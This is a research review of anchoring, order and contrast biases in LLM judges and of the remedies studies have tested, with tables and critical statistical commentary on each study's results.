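Contrast and assimilation are the least understood of these effects. Causal attention lets a later essay's representation draw on the earlier essays and their grades, which explains how they can affect its grade but not whether they will raise or lower it. The studies of internal mechanisms described above did not examine ratings in a series.

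The most direct test would train copies of one model, with the same architecture and starting weights, on different text. Removing all human anchoring from ordinary text is probably impossible, because nobody can identify every anchored estimate. Removing every passage in which a number is followed by a similar one would also remove numbers repeated for reasons other than anchoring. If the model's anchoring then fell, researchers could not tell whether removing the anchored estimates or the other repetitions had caused it.

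Artificial training text would avoid this problem, at least for small models. One version could contain stories in which people see a random number and then give estimates that move toward it. In a second, estimates would be independent of random numbers, but numbers from measurements and informed speakers would be good guides to the answer. In a third, estimates would not move toward either kind of number. Researchers would train one model on each version, then give all three models new questions preceded by a number from a slot machine.

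If only the first model moved toward the number, this would be good evidence that models learn anchoring only from human examples. If the second model moved too, learning to use good evidence would be enough to produce the bias. A shift in the third would point to the architecture or to the basic process of learning to predict text. Repeating the training from several sets of starting weights would show how much the results vary by chance.

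Itzhak and colleagues suggest tracking biases throughout pretraining, which requires no new training if developers have saved intermediate versions of a model. If irrelevant numbers began to influence the model's answers at the same time as it learned to repeat numbers from earlier in a text, that would favour the simpler explanation, that the effect comes from how the model processes context. If the influence appeared much later, when the model had begun to reproduce how people argue and estimate, human text would be a more likely source.

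## Whether instructions and longer reasoning reduce the effects

People who use an LLM judge usually can't retrain it, but they can change its instructions or let it reason for longer before it answers. Both remedies are easy to apply and don't change the texts or their order. They can work only if the model can discount an irrelevant number when warned about it or when given longer to reason.

### Telling the model to ignore a number

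In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun tested four remedies on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two older models. They reused the 12 questions whose prompts included another player's forecast, and instructed the model to reason step by step, to write down general principles first, to ignore the forecast, or to review and correct its own reasoning.

The table, calculated from the published results for each question, shows how far the answers followed the forecasts. A value of 1 means that the average answers after the low and high forecasts differed by as much as the forecasts themselves.

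| Remedy | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the forecast | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Review the reasoning | 0.87 | 0.80 |

With only 12 questions, the small increases may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. The instruction to ignore the forecast may have increased its influence, because it described the forecast as "an answer from a PTF expert", while the original hint did not attribute it to an expert.

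Lou and Sun also tested a fifth remedy on GPT-4, putting both forecasts in the same prompt. On one question, GPT-4 answered 68 without a forecast, about 61 or 76 with one forecast and step-by-step reasoning, depending on the forecast, and 68.5 with both forecasts. On eight of the 12 questions, the forecasts lay on either side of the original answer, and GPT-4 ended up close to that answer. It did not on the other four, including one where two forecasts that both pulled upward raised its answer from 234,700 to 453,543.

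The remedy therefore seems to work because the anchors' opposite effects cancel out. To choose a balancing number, a user needs to know roughly what the model would answer without an anchor, and a user who can find that out could leave the anchor out. The original answer may also be inaccurate. If two players independently forecast a much higher number, raising the estimate may be sensible.

### Warning a judge about earlier scores

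*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested two instructions on GPT-4.1, using one summarisation answer. The prompt either had no history or presented the answer as a revision with an earlier score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. One instruction told the model to analyse each criterion separately before grading. The other told it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. The researchers collected 100 grades for each version of the prompt.

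| Instruction | Grade with no history | Grade with an earlier score | Change | Effect of one extra point in the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 |
| Disregard the history | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

With the warning, the grade no longer depended on whether the earlier score was high or low, but it still fell by about as much as before. This may be because the model had been told that the answer had already failed once. Step-by-step analysis increased both the drop and the influence of the earlier score, and used 18% more tokens.

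The warning made GPT-4.1 grade more generously but did not make it more independent of the earlier score. Grades given with an earlier score rose from 3.82 to 4.04, but grades given with no history to disregard rose slightly more, so the first increase alone doesn't show that the warning partly worked.

The same warning worked better on the compliance messages, where a wrong label had lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 8 percentage points. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. Step-by-step analysis reduced accuracy without a label from 76.3% to 68.0%, and accuracy with the wrong label was 62.6%.

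In this test the label was always wrong, so ignoring it could only help. The researchers didn't test the warning with correct labels, where following it would have meant ignoring useful information.

### Seven remedies on the same questions

Huang and colleagues compared seven remedies on two small post-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the SynAnchors questions. Four change only the conversation. The simplest asks the model to think cautiously about the question. Another adds a background fact, such as the number of households in the UK for a question about plastic packaging. A third gives the model another turn to rethink its answer.

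The most elaborate method, Anti-DP, is named after the dual-process theory of human thought, in which slow deliberation can correct fast intuition. After the usual exchange, the prompt tells the model to set its own criteria for the answer, as if nobody had mentioned a reference value. The model writes up to 128 tokens of reasoning and then answers again.

The table shows the percentage of questions that counted as anchored.

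| Remedy | Llama, compare-then-estimate | Llama, irrelevant number | Qwen, compare-then-estimate | Qwen, irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Request for caution | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Background fact | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Second attempt | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Anti-DP | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

Anti-DP halved Llama's rate in the compare-then-estimate test and cut Qwen's by about a fifth. Across both tests combined, though, Llama's rate fell only from 34.7% to 24.7%, and Qwen's barely changed (40.0% to 40.8%). Llama's result was the best of 14 (seven remedies on two models), so part of the improvement may be luck.

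All of these remedies made the irrelevant-number results worse, but anchoring may not have increased. A longer exchange can make answers more variable, which raises the relative error even if anchoring stays the same. The background facts may also have introduced new anchors, since the example about UK households contains its own number (27.8 million).

Another remedy, DoLa, has the model choose tokens by contrasting predictions from an early layer with those from the final layer. Across the two models and two settings, the change in the overall rate ranged from −2.0 to +3.8 percentage points.

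*The Bias is in the Details* (2025), a broader comparison of 45 models using 220 scenarios written by psychologists, is more encouraging about prompt wording. It reports that more specific prompts reduced bias by up to 14.9%. That is the maximum across several biases, so the typical benefit for anchoring could be much smaller.

### Letting the model rewrite the prompt

One can ask a model to remove a misleading sentence instead of warning the model about it. Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this self-help in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*. The model rewrites the original prompt so that it would not bias a reviewer, then answers the new version. They tested the method on decisions about university applicants with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models.

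Self-help, in which the model rewrites the question to remove bias, worked well when the wording caused the bias. GPT-4 admitted 37.5% of applicants when asked whether to admit them, but 78.0% when asked whether to reject them. After GPT-4 rewrote the questions, the admission rates were 27.0% and 28.0%.

In Echterhoff and colleagues' test of anchoring, the suspected cause was the model's own earlier decisions, which were still in the conversation, so the researchers could not remove it by deleting a sentence from the prompt. They showed the model all the applicants and its decisions, and asked it to change any that might be biased. GPT-4 changed 17.5% of them, GPT-3.5 changed 5.2%, and the Llama models changed 40% to 52%. Changing a decision does not necessarily make it less biased, and the researchers took the high Llama rates as a sign of inconsistency.

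To measure the effect of order, they presented the same applicants in different sequences. With two possible decisions, their formula reduces to

consistency = average of |applicant's admission rate − overall admission rate|

The score is the average difference between each applicant's admission rate across orders and the overall admission rate. If the overall rate is 30%, an applicant whom the model admits in every order contributes 0.7. If order decided everything, each applicant's rate would be close to 30% and the score would be near zero. Self-help raised GPT-4's score only from 0.250 to 0.283, left GPT-3.5's at 0.362 and lowered the larger Llama model's from 0.200 to 0.120. A general reminder to avoid cognitive bias raised the scores of both Llama models but lowered those of both GPT models.

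The scores are also hard to compare across remedies because they depend on the admission rate. A perfectly consistent judge that admits a share A of applicants scores 2A(1 − A), which is 0.42 when it admits 30% of them and 0.18 when it admits 10%. A remedy that made the model stricter could therefore lower the score without making order matter more.

*Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that repeats the rewriting. The model splits the prompt into sentences, flags the biased ones, names the type of bias and rewrites them, until no problem remains. On a financial classification task with three misleading hints at once, GPT-4o was right 19% of the time without help, 88% with self-help and 96% with the repeated method. GPT-3.5 was right 1.6%, 45.6% and 84.8% of the time, respectively.

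The test did not cover anchoring, and its hints always favoured the wrong answer. One hint, for example, was that most people had chosen that answer. Deleting such a hint could therefore only improve accuracy. When most people are right, deleting it removes evidence, and the test could not detect that loss.

### Measuring how much a model reasons

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether more reasoning reduces bias. The experiment used 30 short management scenarios from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a control version and a version with the biasing feature, and the model chose from a fixed scale of options. Seven models from four families answered each version ten times at each reasoning setting, and some anchoring prompts included an extra instruction. The experiment totaled 12,350 calls.

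Kraishan set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens for reasoning, then recorded how many tokens the models really used:

| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude's reasoning grew clearly longer as the limit increased. The service that relayed the requests converted GPT-5.1's limits into a single level of effort, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded theirs and kept reasoning even at a limit of zero. Several conditions with different requested limits were nearly identical, so Kraishan analysed the tokens used instead and left out the zero-limit answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

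The bias score is

score = direction × (average option with the feature − average option without it) / (number of options − 1)

where the direction is +1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. The table gives the averages over all models and settings.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing (gains or losses in the wording) | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
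| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability (relying on examples that come easily to mind) | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction, and all seven models showed it. Its score of 0.163 is a shift of about 16 percentage points toward the anchor on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Framing was reliably reversed. The averages for the other four biases were also negative, but none differed reliably from zero after correction for multiple tests.

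Reasoning did not make the models less biased. Bias scores, ignoring direction, were slightly higher in the reasoning models of all four families, by 0.031 on average (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074), so the difference may be due to chance. Within each model, the size of the bias did not reliably fall as reasoning tokens increased. The experiment covers at most about 3,400 tokens per answer, and far fewer for Claude and GPT-5.1.

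### Restating the numbers

In another condition, Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before they answered. Anchoring fell on all five items, by between 0.004 and 0.036. The average fall was 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, which is equivalent to 1.5 percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%. Anchoring fell in five of the seven models.

The result falls just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.057), but a lower p-value would have been hard to get with only five items. A sign test, which counts only how many items moved each way, cannot reach significance with five items, because it gives p = 0.063 even when all five move the same way. With six items all moving the same way, it would give p = 0.031.

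Kraishan reasonably presents the instruction as an easy remedy worth testing. The suggestion that it did what no amount of reasoning could is harder to support, because neither the instruction nor the reasoning had a significant effect and the experiment did not compare them directly. The instruction also made the models write something before answering, so asking them to restate another part of the prompt, such as the names, would show whether restating the numbers in particular mattered.

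The SynAnchors study offers weak evidence in the other direction. Huang and colleagues found fewer mentions of the anchor in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on questions where anchoring was mild, and concluded that other information had diluted the anchor. But a model may mention an anchor more often because it is relying on it, so this pattern doesn't show that mentioning the anchor strengthens its effect. Kraishan's experiment is better evidence about cause because it controlled whether the anchor was mentioned, although the effect it found was tiny.

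### Why the studies of reasoning disagree

Huang and colleagues found the lowest overall rates of anchoring in two reasoning models and recommend reasoning as a remedy. Takenami and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring in price negotiations, though their results for individual models were mixed.

The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. In SynAnchors, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B differ from the other models in size, training and knowledge as well as in reasoning. The negotiation study included a closer pair, QwQ and Qwen2.5, but those two also differ in further training. Kraishan isolated the effect of reasoning much better for Claude and GPT-5.1 by comparing the same weights with reasoning on and off, though the DeepSeek and Qwen comparisons still involved different models.

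The questions also differ. Most SynAnchors questions have a factual answer that a model can work towards. For example, it can estimate how much plastic packaging UK homes discard, without relying on the anchor, by multiplying the number of households by a plausible amount for each. How much a manager should spend on promoting a service has no factual answer, and more reasoning may only produce better arguments for a figure near the anchor. If this explanation is right, reasoning reduces anchoring by making the model better informed, and would help less with an essay grade than with a factual estimate.

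Kraishan's main comparison combined six biases and ignored direction, so it could also hide a benefit specific to anchoring. On anchoring alone, Qwen3's thinking version had the lowest average (0.11) and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning had the highest (0.20). Two extremes among seven models are weak evidence, but they point in the opposite direction from the overall result. Anchoring showed no reliable trend as reasoning tokens increased, but a test with five items could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

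Kraishan reports that *The Bias is in the Details* found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ resisted framing better than other models but had no comparable advantage on other biases. This result fits the idea that the effect of reasoning depends on the task.

### Giving the judge a personality

Psychologists have linked some personality traits, such as openness, to weaker cognitive biases in people. In December 2025, Chen, Fang and colleagues tested whether a language model judge playing such a personality shows less threshold priming, the contrast effect in which judges score passages lower after seeing highly relevant ones. They had a language model write instructions for ten personalities, a high and a low version of each of five traits.

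Three older models scored passages for 49 search queries. For each personality, the researchers measured the gap between scores after relevant and irrelevant openings, and counted how often this gap was smaller than the gap with no personality. Each model had eight comparisons, covering four batch lengths and two levels of relevance.

| Personality | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
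| High agreeableness | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Low conscientiousness | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| High openness | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Low neuroticism | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| High neuroticism | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The researchers chose the best personality for each model using the same comparisons they used to measure its benefit, and reported no test on fresh data. Choosing the winner this way exaggerates its benefit. If every comparison were a coin toss, the best of ten personalities would win at least six out of eight about 79% of the time. The best result for GPT-3.5 is therefore no evidence of a real benefit. Eight out of eight is much less likely by chance, but the eight comparisons use the same queries, so they are not independent.

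The results across models are also discouraging. Agreeableness did better in every comparison on both Llama models and in none on GPT-3.5. On Llama-3-8B, high neuroticism did better than low neuroticism, the opposite of what the human research suggests. Across all ten personalities, GPT-3.5 did better than its default in only 27 of 80 comparisons.

A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, because a judge that gave every passage a 2 would show no priming but would be useless. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check accuracy. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) uses a similar measure for admissions decisions, subtracting the absolute bias with a personality prompt from the absolute bias without one. In the negotiation study, Takenami and colleagues found no significant correlation between personality and anchoring.

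### What a fair test needs

To test a remedy fairly, researchers would choose it using one set of items and measure its benefit on another. The number of items matters more than the number of calls. Kraishan made thousands of calls but could test the restating instruction on only five anchoring items. Researchers also need to test a remedy on models that weren't used to select it, because Llama and Qwen responded so differently to Anti-DP.

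Each remedy should also be tested without an anchor, because an instruction can change a judge's grades even when there is no anchoring to correct. The tests with anchors should include both low and high ones. In the experiment with GPT-4.1, every earlier score was below the pass mark, so any instruction that made the judge more generous would have seemed to help. With high anchors, the same generosity would push grades further from the right answer. Comparing the remedy with a neutral instruction of similar length would show whether the remedy's wording matters or whether any extra text has the same effect.

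Finally, the test should include some numbers that the judge should take into account. The judge in the earlier example would give an essay 12 without seeing another score, but gives it 15 when the prompt mentions an earlier score of 16. If the 16 is random, the right grade is 12, so 15 is 3 marks too high. If the 16 comes from an examiner as reliable as the judge, the right grade is 14, the average of 12 and 16, so 15 is only 1 mark too high. A warning that makes the judge ignore every earlier score keeps the grade at 12, which is right in the random case but 2 marks too low in the reliable one.

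If q is the share of earlier scores that are reliable, the average error is

without the warning: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3

with the warning: q × 2

The two are equal when q is 0.75, so the warning helps if fewer than three quarters of the scores are reliable and does harm if more are. A test that contains only random or false numbers cannot show this threshold, and would make the least selective remedy look best.

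## Whether reordering, statistical correction and retraining reduce the effects

Warnings and longer reasoning leave the irrelevant number, the order and the earlier verdicts in place, and rely on the model to discount them. Users can instead change the model's input, correct its verdicts afterwards, or change the model.

### Removing the cause

Earlier essays and verdicts can't influence a judge that grades each essay in a fresh session, because the prompt doesn't contain them. Hiding an earlier score of the same essay also keeps the judge from anchoring on it. Other effects can remain, because the instructions may still contain an irrelevant number and the rubric still has to list its scores in some order.

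Judging each essay in a fresh session takes more input tokens than judging all of them in one batch, because each session repeats the rubric. With a rubric of 1,500 tokens and 30 essays of 500 tokens each, one batch takes 16,500 input tokens, while 30 separate sessions take 60,000. The batch uses fewer tokens only if the user runs it three times or fewer. Ten reshuffled batches would take 165,000.

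Judging essays in separate sessions also loses the shared standard that a batch provides. Li and Ding compare a batch to a grant panel, which assesses each proposal against the others. A judge that sees one essay at a time has only the rubric to go by, and may give most essays similar marks. Similarly, the models in Marks and Vollberg's study rated small and large wins almost alike when they saw one amount at a time. Hiding an earlier score from the judge also removes evidence about the essay if that score is reliable.

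In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared judging two answers side by side with scoring each separately from 0 to 10. On a large set of pairs, each with one correct answer, Llama-3.1-8B picked the correct answer in both orders 30.2% of the time. When it scored the answers separately, the correct one got the higher score 42.9% of the time, and the two tied 25.1% of the time.

This comparison favours separate scoring, because the side-by-side judge has to be right in both orders. Random guessing would achieve this 25% of the time, whereas random separate scores would favour the correct answer in half of the cases without ties. If a tie counts as half right and the two orders are averaged, accuracy is about 55% for separate scoring and 54% for side-by-side judging. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs, the figures are 60% and 55%. Separate scoring therefore removed the effect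 of order without making this model less accurate.

### Swapping and averaging

When a task requires a direct comparison, the usual remedy for position bias is to judge the pair in both orders and average the results. In the earlier example, a judge that gives the first text a bonus picks our essay 73% of the time when it comes first and 35% when it comes second. The average is 54%, compared with 55% for a judge with no position bias. Averaging therefore still identifies the preferred essay but slightly understates the preference for it.

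If the position bonus is the same in both orders, the average across them always favours the better text, but a strong bonus can make its lead very small. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries, being second was worth about 4.7 in log-odds. Without that bonus, a summary with a quality advantage of 2 on the same scale would win 88% of the time. With it, the summary would win 99.9% of the time in second place and 6% in first, a mean of 53%. A lead of 3 points over 50% takes far more comparisons to detect than a lead of 38.

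Averaging the log-odds instead recovers the essay's full quality advantage, 0.2 in log-odds. But most judges return a verdict without its probability, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the bonus from many pairs that the judge has compared in both orders. They also recommend allowing ties, because a 55 to 45 split between two texts could come from a judge that would never call a tie or from one that would call a tie nine times out of ten if the prompt allowed it.

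Under a stricter rule, a text wins only if it is preferred in both orders, and any other result is a tie. Our essay would then win 26% of the time, lose 17% and tie 57%. This rule stops position from deciding a win by itself, but it turns many weak preferences into ties.

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments, but it doesn't depend on a bias measured on one task staying the same on another.

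### Reordering the scores in a rubric

The same idea works for a rubric that describes five possible scores. Xu and colleagues built ten balanced orders from the usual order, the reverse order and the rotations of both. For stories and news summaries that people had also rated, they compared the average score over these orders with the averages over ten random orders and over ten repeats of the usual order.

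Scores from balanced orders agreed with the human ratings significantly better than scores from repeats of the usual order in eight of 12 combinations of judge and data set, and never significantly worse. For GPT-OSS-20B, which favours the first score on the list, the correlation with human ratings of summaries rose by 0.083. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that improved, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%.

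Xu and colleagues conclude that reordering improves agreement with people only when the judge is strongly biased. But GPT-OSS-120B has almost no position bias, and its agreement on summaries also rose slightly (by 0.018). Part of the benefit may come from finer scores, since averages over different orders rarely tie. A probability-weighted average from a single prompt also gives fractional scores, so comparing reordering with it would show how much of the gain comes from removing position bias.

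### Finding the best item in shuffled batches

For batches, the usual procedure is to show the judge the same items in many random orders and score each item by the share of batches in which the judge accepts it. Li and Ding used the statistical model they had fitted to the serial effects of three judges to examine when this works.

Li and Ding prove that the chance of finding the best item by shuffling and averaging approaches 100% as the number of batches grows, provided the top two items are far enough apart. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30 proposals, their formula shows that a gap of more than about 2.3 percentage points between the top two expected acceptance rates is enough. Some gap is necessary because an item never follows itself, so the top two items follow slightly different sets of items even after shuffling.

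A Williams square is a more careful way of choosing the orders. For four essays, it looks like this:

| Batch | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In a balanced Latin square, each essay appears once in every position and immediately follows every other essay exactly once. Simple rotation achieves only the first of these. Balanced squares exist for any even number of essays, and a full one needs as many batches as there are essays.

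Li and Ding simulated batches of six items, one slightly better than the other five. With a judge modelled on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far more lenient toward the first item, Williams squares raised the chance of finding the best item from 46.7% to 47.9% with six batches, and from 48.1% to 51.2% with 18. They did not help with a judge modelled on Gemini, whose acceptance rate hardly varies with position. Williams squares require no extra tokens, so even a small gain may be worthwhile. The gain should shrink in longer batches, because the bias mainly affects the first position.

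### Comparing two groups

Shuffling and averaging can give a misleading comparison of two groups, such as the answers of two models. Suppose group A contains two essays that each have log-odds of acceptance of 1, and group B contains one essay with log-odds of −1 and another with 3. Both groups average 1. A second, stricter judge gives every essay log-odds 2 lower, so both groups average −1.

| Judge | Acceptance rates in group A | Average | Acceptance rates in group B | Average |
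|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 73%, 73% | 73% | 27%, 95% | 61% |
| Strict | 27%, 27% | 27% | 5%, 73% | 39% |

Group A appears 12 points better under the lenient judge and 12 points worse under the strict one, although the two groups have equal average log-odds under both. Running more batches doesn't remove this difference. It only makes the estimates of the 73% and the 61% more precise, so the difference becomes more statistically significant.

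This example contains no order effect. The discrepancy arises because probabilities are compressed near 0% and 100%, so a very good essay cannot raise the average as much as a weak one lowers it. Shuffling can't change that compression. But serial effects change the size of the discrepancy by moving items up or down the scale.

Whether the result is an error depends on the question. Li and Ding define a group's quality as its average log-odds, and by that definition the two groups are equal. For predicting how many essays the lenient judge will accept, the acceptance rates are the right measure, and group A's is higher. It is a mistake to present that difference as a difference in quality that would also hold for a stricter judge.

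Li and Ding instead estimate each item's log-odds with the fitted model and average them within each group. They simulated two groups of 15 items with equal average quality but very different spreads, so a valid test should find a significant difference about 5% of the time. Comparing acceptance rates found one 18.1% of the time with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. A standard test based on the fitted model stayed between 3.8% and 5.5%. When the groups truly differed in average quality and had the same spread, both methods nearly always identified the better one.

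The fitted model is less reliable with few batches. One simulation used a judge that, like Haiku, reacts to its last three verdicts. With 30 batches, a model that accounted for only the last verdict gave false positives 24.5% of the time, about as often as comparing acceptance rates did (26.0%). With 90 batches, the model's false positive rate fell to 6.0%, while the rate from comparing acceptance rates rose to 51.0%. These tests used a resampling method, which also gave too many false positives with 30 batches when the model was correct.

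Li and Ding also applied both methods to real judgments. Two statistical techniques, GNC-lasso and the graphical lasso, had each found 15 pairs of related terms in statistics papers that the other had missed. The three judges saw these pairs in 160 shuffled batches and decided whether each was a meaningful association. An earlier human evaluation had favoured GNC-lasso.

| Judge | Comparing acceptance rates | Fitted model |
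|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Favours GNC-lasso | Favours GNC-lasso |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No significant difference | Favours GNC-lasso |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Favours the graphical lasso | No significant difference |

The fitted model is closer to the human verdict, but this is only one example, and its reference answer is doubtful. The human evaluation comes from the 2020 paper that introduced GNC-lasso, and Li was its first author. Gemini also gave the same verdict in every batch on 60% of the pairs. The data don't limit how extreme the log-odds could be for those pairs, so the fitted result depends partly on an added assumption that very extreme values are unlikely.

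### Subtracting an estimated preference

One can also estimate a bias and subtract it, rather than cancel it by showing several orders. PriDe, an early method of this kind from *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, estimates how strongly a model prefers each option letter regardless of content. Suppose a judge choosing between A and B gives A a probability of 60%, or log-odds of 0.41. If its preference for the letter A adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the corrected log-odds are −0.09 and the probability is 48%, so the judge's choice changes from A to B.

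PriDe needs no correct answers and adds very little computation. Its developers report that it transfers between subject areas, but this isn't safe to assume for other judges, since Clef Flash's label preference reversed between jokes and summaries. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that PriDe corrects the probability of the answer's first token, and that a model that writes its answer out as text may not have the same bias.

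In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) estimate position bias from verdicts alone, which makes the method usable with commercial models. For each judge, they assume that

log-odds that text i beats text j = quality of i − quality of j ± order bonus

with a plus sign if i comes first and a minus sign if it comes second. Pairs judged in both orders reveal the bonus, as before, but a loop of comparisons can also reveal it. Suppose a judge compares essay A with B, B with C, and C with A, and the first-named essay always comes first. The differences in quality add up to zero around the loop, so the sum of the three log-odds is three times the bonus.

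Cai and colleagues also show why the bonus should be part of the model from the start. Suppose A is better than B by 2 in log-odds, B is better than C by 2, and the judge adds a bonus of 3 to whichever is shown first. Averaged over both orders, A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C 63% of the time, and A beats C 87% of the time. In log-odds, these leads are 0.54, 0.54 and 1.86. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only about 1.07, so no single set of quality scores can fit all three results.

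The researchers collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three sets of answers that people had also compared. They used the verdicts to rank the language models that had written the answers, which numbered 20, six and five in the three sets. In one test, they used five order-sensitive judges and swapped the answer order in only 5% of comparisons. A method that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became markedly worse at predicting new human preferences, while *DIAL* remained stable, even when they added eight artificial judges that based their verdicts only on position.

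In *DIAL*, Cai and colleagues fitted a single bonus for each judge on each data set. Their results support measuring the bias on the task at hand, but don't show that a bonus fitted on one task works on another. A single bonus would also fit poorly if the judge favoured the first position on some kinds of question and the second on others. The researchers list richer models of position and ties as future work.

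### Making attention independent of order

Users of open models can address order effects more directly by changing the two operations that make the model's computation depend on order. PINE, a method from Wang and colleagues, does this without further training. It lets the model use each essay when processing the other, whichever comes first. Within an essay, the model still processes each word using only the words before it.

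PINE also replaces the essays' original positions in the prompt. When a token in one essay attends to the other essays, PINE places that token's essay last and orders the others by importance, with the most important one nearest to it. It calculates importance from attention scores without position encoding, so the original order has no influence. Wang and colleagues prove that, with these changes at every layer, the output is the same whichever essay comes first.

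PINE was tested with nine models on RewardBench, which consists of pairs of answers from 23 data sets. The table shows the accuracy of six of those models on the benchmark's reasoning questions. The shuffled test puts the correct answer in a random position, and the "average" is the mean of the first two columns.

| Model | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Average | Shuffled | PINE |
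|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |

Wang and colleagues report that PINE improves accuracy by 8 to 10 points over the shuffled test in most cases. But the shuffled results look too low. Each pair appears in one of the two orders, so the accuracy should be close to the average of the two. For the first four models in the table, it is below the result for either order, which random shuffling should almost never produce. Across all nine models, PINE gains 7.1 points over the shuffled test but only about 3.6 over the average of the two orders. On RewardBench as a whole, using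 the average as the baseline reduces the gain from 1.7 points to 0.8.

PINE took about twice as long as ordinary judging, which is roughly as long as swapping takes. In a question-answering test with 20 documents, it took about eight times as long, although Wang and colleagues had not optimised the code. It was 1.2 points more accurate than the ordinary model with ten documents and 2.0 points less accurate with 20. On mathematical problems whose conditions can come in any order, it raised accuracy by 12.6 points for a 7B model and 5.3 points for a 110B model. These are good tests on varied tasks, but all the models date from 2024 or earlier, and PINE requires changing the model's attention mechanism, which users of commercial models can't do.

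Even when it works perfectly, PINE removes only the influence of order. A brilliant essay can still shift the grade of a middling one in the same batch, through contrast or assimilation.

### Training a judge to give the same verdict twice

Whitehouse and colleagues trained judges by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They used 22,000 pairs, each containing a good and a bad answer to a chat request or mathematical problem, and put both orders of each pair in the same training batch. The basic version of the training rewarded every correct verdict, while a stricter version rewarded the judge only if it was right in both orders.

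The table gives the results of side-by-side judging on the large set of pairs with one correct answer and on JudgeBench. A verdict is "changed" if it depends on the order of the two answers.

| Judge | Right in both orders (large set) | Changed (large set) | Right in both orders (JudgeBench) | Changed (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
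| Trained on one random order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Rewarded only if right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trained on both orders | 61.2% | 21.9% | 60.0% | 20.6% |

The stricter reward made the 8B judge more consistent, but it still changed more than a quarter of its verdicts when the order changed. On JudgeBench it was right 52.3% of the time in one order and 64.6% in the other. Showing both orders during training had little effect on the large set unless the reward also depended on both.

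The benefits carried over to new tasks, since the tests included science, coding and instruction-following questions that were not in the training data. There is less evidence on other models, because Whitehouse and colleagues trained only two Llama models and report the stricter reward only for the smaller one. Training takes more work at the outset than swapping, but a consistent judge would then not need to judge every pair twice. The 8B judge isn't consistent enough for that, since a quarter of its verdicts still change. Cai and colleagues cite two 2026 projects, *FairJudge* and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, that also train judges to reduce their biases.

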